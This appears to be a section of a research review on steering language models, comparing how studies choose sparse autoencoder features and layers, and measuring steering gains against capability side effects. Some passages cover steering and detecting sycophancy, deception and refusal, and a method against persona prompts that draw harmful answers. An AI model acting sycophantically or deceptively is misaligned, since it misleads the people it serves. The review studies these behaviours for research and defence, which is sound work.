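AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, supplies pairs of a feature and a written description of its concept. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it relates to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

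| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, published AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
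| Prompting, published AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they get this figure by comparing their filtered results with the published ones. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the difference from the published result was already present in the unfiltered runs.

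They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unfiltered scores are higher. The order of averaging probably contributes too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes AxBench as computing the harmonic mean for each text and then averaging over texts. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five texts and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one text gets 2 for concept, 0 for fluency and 2 for the instruction, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each text has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging the ratings first can never give a lower score than averaging the harmonic means.

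AxBench partly addresses the worry about counting the same tokens, because its judge compares the text with a description of the concept and doesn't use L. If high-scoring features promoted tokens unrelated to their descriptions, the filter should not have helped. But Arad and colleagues still used generation success, along with perplexity, to choose the steering strength for each concept. Generation success is a poor guide to the best strength for a feature that barely promotes the tokens in L. The features that the filter removes may therefore have scored lower because their strengths were poorly chosen, which would exaggerate the filter's benefit.

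The filter also changes which concepts are scored. The filtered scores cover only the features that pass, rather than all the pairs, and Arad and colleagues don't report how many pass. Filtering doesn't help a researcher who needs to steer towards a particular concept if its feature fails the test and there is no substitute. It also makes the scores harder to compare with those of ReFT-r1, a method that learns a direction from labelled examples, because ReFT-r1's score includes the difficult concepts.

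Other ways of choosing features for steering can work better than the output score. On AxBench, Liu and colleagues selected features more successfully with their agent than with an output-score filter.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that the text that activates a feature can be a good guide if researchers use it more carefully. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each feature, they measured how well the share of tokens that activated it predicted each tag. They kept the best matches with an output score above 0.001 and labelled those features with the matching tags. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA fine-tuning.

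Dropping the output score from this procedure reduced performance only modestly. Even without it, the chosen features steered better than random ones under their old labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. This is consistent with the low value that Arad and colleagues place on the input score, because that score only tests whether single activating tokens match the logit lens. A feature active throughout posts about baseball could therefore have an input score near zero.

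The AxBench judge isn't fully reliable either. Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that matched the label but got a concept score of 0, which makes the harmonic mean 0 however fluent the text is.

### What activations can and can't identify

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that scores computed from natural prompts, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the model's answer, can't in general determine what happens when a researcher changes that feature.

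Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 on every prompt. The recorded activations and outputs then can't distinguish a model whose output is x₁ from one whose output is x₁ + 5x₂. But steering that raises x₂ by 1 leaves the first model's output unchanged and adds 5 to the second's.

Steering often moves activations in directions like x₂. In the groups of prompts that Guo, Li and Chen used for evaluation, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the directions in which the activations varied. Each group had at most 11 prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. Larger groups would cover more directions, so this result reflects the small samples more than natural text in general.

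Researchers with access to the model can avoid the problem by applying the gradient estimate from attribution patching to the planned change. Guo, Li and Chen compared this estimate with the effect implied by a linear probe, which fits the output to the feature's activation at the last token. The two can differ for three reasons:

- The slope that the probe fits across prompts may not match the model's local response if that response is curved.
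- A feature may vary together with other activations that affect the output, so the probe credits it with their effect.
- The size of an ablation varies between prompts and may be largest where the model is most or least sensitive.

They tested both predictions on four combinations of model and sparse autoencoder, with models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%. The probe probably did worse than chance because it often predicted no change. It predicts no change for a feature that is never active at the last token, even if ablating that feature at an earlier token affects the answer.

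Features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation, statistical tests or probes. As with the output score, selection and testing used the same measure, in this case the log-probability of the answer. The gradient estimate closely matched the effects of weak steering and was still better than the probe when steering was as strong as the feature's highest natural activation.

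### Gradients for steering and activations for detection

A feature that is poor for steering may still be useful for detecting a concept. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared the two uses on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They built a direction for each concept from contrasting examples, such as the same sentence with "he" or "she", rather than searching a dictionary for one.

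The simplest version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages the differences between the activations of the two examples and is a standard way to make steering vectors. Drechsel and Herbold also averaged differences between gradients, with respect to either the activations or the model's weights. For detection, they measured how well each direction separated the concept from neutral text and from related concepts. For intervention, they measured how much each direction raised or lowered the probability of the target word.

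They limited side effects by requiring that 1/(1 + loss) on general text stay at or above 99% of its original value. If the original loss is 3, it can rise to 3.04, which increases perplexity by about 4%. Each method could use the strongest intervention that met this limit.

CAA was best at detection, but weight gradients were best at intervention. Activation gradients changed the target probability about twice as much as CAA, although both methods add a vector to the same activations. The sparse autoencoder features had the weakest average effect. Drechsel and Herbold had chosen these features by how well each detected the concept, so the result directly tests the usual way of choosing features.

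Timing may explain some of the gap between sparse autoencoder features and gradient methods. The activations for "he" and "she" differ only after the model has processed the word, but an intervention has to act before the model outputs it. Gradients avoid this problem because researchers can compute them for either word at the preceding position. When Drechsel and Herbold selected sparse autoencoder features from that earlier position, the features' average effect rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods.

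Detection worked better with a single layer than with all layers together in 83.7% of comparisons on new data. For intervention, the differences were smaller and less consistent. But Drechsel and Herbold chose the layers by detection performance and used the same ones to test intervention, so they didn't measure how well each direction steers at the layer where it steers best. All the tests were also limited to the next word.

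### Choosing a layer by behavioural gain

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (November 2026) chose layers by their effect on behaviour and then measured the negative side effects of steering. Raj used CAA to steer seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Each test question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The score B is the average probability of that answer, and the behavioural gain is how far steering moves B in the intended direction. Raj first tried every layer at strengths of −1 and +1. Raj then tried nine layers around the one with the largest difference, at strengths up to 2 in both directions, and selected the layer with the highest sum of best upward gain and best downward gain.

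The selected layers were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1, 13 to 15 of 32 in Mistral and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. The best depth thus varied more between models than between behaviours in the same model.

Raj considered capability only after fixing the layer, measuring it by accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). Raj accepted a steering strength if the lower confidence bound of the change in accuracy stayed within a permitted loss on all three, then chose the accepted strength with the largest gain and tested it on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases for each permitted loss.

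| Permitted loss | Cases with an acceptable strength above zero | Passed both tests on new questions | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavioural gains were stable, averaging 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. With a permitted capability loss of 1 point, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their gain, but only 9 stayed within that limit. Raj also tried random directions that changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence as the steering directions. Their average gain was close to zero, so disruption alone doesn't explain the behavioural gains.

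The failures at 1 point don't necessarily mean that capability fell, because the test used at most 1,500 questions per benchmark. If steering corrects 45 of 1,500 answers and makes 45 others wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the lower bound on the change is more than 1 point below zero. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to sample size.

Passing the three benchmarks didn't protect other abilities. With a permitted loss of 3 points, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop in accuracy was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

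The gain on two-choice questions also didn't always carry over to free text. A language model rated how strongly written answers showed three of the behaviours, on a scale from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scored 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 when steered in either direction, so steering against it made it slightly worse. The best layer for two-choice questions may therefore not be the best for free text.

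Using the same layer for every concept can be misleading too. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best combination of layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models. The best layer varied considerably between concepts, and for some, a small change in layer or strength caused a steep drop in performance. A low score at a fixed layer, as in AxBench, may therefore mean only that the concept needs a different layer.

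They also tested a score that could narrow the search before any steering. For each layer, they took the differences between activations on contrasting prompts and measured how closely they agreed in direction. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. Quality hardly changed overall, but it fell noticeably in 8 of 60 cases, by as much as 10.8 points out of 100. The score is therefore useful for shortlisting layers but not safe for choosing a single one.

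### One layer for detection and a block for steering

Bajwa and Poesio (October 2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose layers separately for detecting and steering behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For detection, they chose the earliest layer at which a simple probe best separated examples with and without a behaviour. For steering, they added a direction at each layer in turn and chose the five adjacent layers with the highest total effect.

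They measured this effect by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

NIE = [D(steered transcripts without the behaviour) − D(the same transcripts unsteered)] / [D(transcripts with the behaviour) − D(transcripts without it)].

It is 0 if steering changes nothing and 1 if the model judges the steered transcripts as it judges those that show the behaviour.

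| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering block |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For high-stakes situations and sycophancy, the best detection layer comes nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block, so a researcher who steered there would intervene much later than the layers chosen by the steering score. For deception, the two choices overlap, but this means little because detection was almost perfect at every layer from 11 to 20, and the detection layer was picked by a rule of taking the earliest.

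The steering score measures how the model judges a transcript, not how it behaves. Bajwa and Poesio also had a language model rate generated answers from 1 to 10. For deception, these ratings barely changed even where the NIE did. For sycophancy on mathematics questions, steering at a strength of 1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42, while the NIE fell to −0.92. The coherence of the text at that strength was only 4.17 out of 10, compared with 9.21 at half the strength.

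The ratings weren't used to choose the block of layers 6 to 10, so those layers may not be the best place to change what the model writes. Raj studied sycophancy in the same model and used the probability of a sycophantic answer to select layer 16. The two studies also used different questions and built their directions differently, so the score may not be the only reason they selected different layers. Neither result is enough to conclude that sycophancy in Llama 3.1 is located in the selected layers.

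### Does the best layer change when side effects count?

None of the studies above answers this directly. Raj chose the layer before testing capability and didn't reconsider the choice after limiting capability loss. Suppose layer A reaches a gain of 0.30 at full strength but only 0.05 within the permitted capability loss, while layer B reaches 0.20 without any loss. Raj's procedure would choose layer A and report a usable gain of 0.05, although layer B would give 0.20.

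Testing all the candidates would have taken much more compute. For one behaviour, testing eight nonzero strengths at one layer requires about 35,000 answers to the capability questions used for selection. Repeating this at all nine layers near the peak would require about 318,000.

The best layer will probably change in some cases once side effects are counted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that stronger steering generally brings larger side effects. In Raj's tests, the loss on Wikipedia text also rose with the size of the steering vector relative to the residual stream (a rank correlation of 0.819). A layer that achieves the same gain with a smaller vector relative to its residual stream is therefore likely to do less damage, even if another layer has a higher maximum gain. In weight editing, adding locality to the comparison can also change which layer is best.

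However, a feature that needs little steering strength may still have side effects. Khan and colleagues measured the smallest strength at which a feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions were close to those of many others tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.546, probably because steering with such a feature also activates its neighbours. Those neighbours may contribute to refusal but also change other behaviour, and Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work.

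Their results also show more steering failures at a later layer, although later layers have been found to have higher output scores. In Gemma-2-9B, 46% of features at layer 36 failed to reach the target within the tested strengths, compared with 3% at layer 20, and all the features had passed an output-score filter. Changing a decision such as refusal may require more subsequent layers than promoting a single word does. But the size of the residual stream also changes with depth, so the same strength can be smaller relative to the stream in a later layer, which is why Raj reports strength relative to the stream.

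*The Assistant Axis* (2026) considered side effects when choosing layers. Its method limits how far a model's activations can move from those of its usual assistant role, to prevent harmful answers to prompts that give the model another persona. The study varied the position and number of adjacent layers where the limit applied, and measured both harmful answers and performance on four capability tests. The best compromise was eight layers in a Qwen model and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B, both at middle to late depths. Comparing these layers with those that most reduce harmful answers, regardless of capability, would show how much the side effects matter.
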